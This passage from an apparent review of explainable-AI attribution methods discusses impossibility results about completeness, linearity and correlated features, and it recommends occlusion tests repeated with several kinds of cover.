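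Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the problem lies in the axioms attributions are expected to satisfy. They prove that any attribution satisfying completeness, linearity and a few further conditions equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that depends on how curved the model is. They therefore drop completeness but keep linearity, and build attributions from the simplest possible functions. One of these methods explains a feature by averaging the model's output over all values of the other features. Without completeness, attributions no longer have to add up to the model's output, the property that makes class activation maps and LRP attractive.

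*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be all three of faithful, stable and complete. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use different features. The result matters more to someone who retrains a classifier and expects the same map than to an auditor who examines one fixed model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question, then running the model many times on inputs that answer it. Covering the car and the road in turn follows this approach. The answer still depends on what is used as the cover, as the black patches in the MRI study show, so the auditor should repeat the test with more than one kind of cover.
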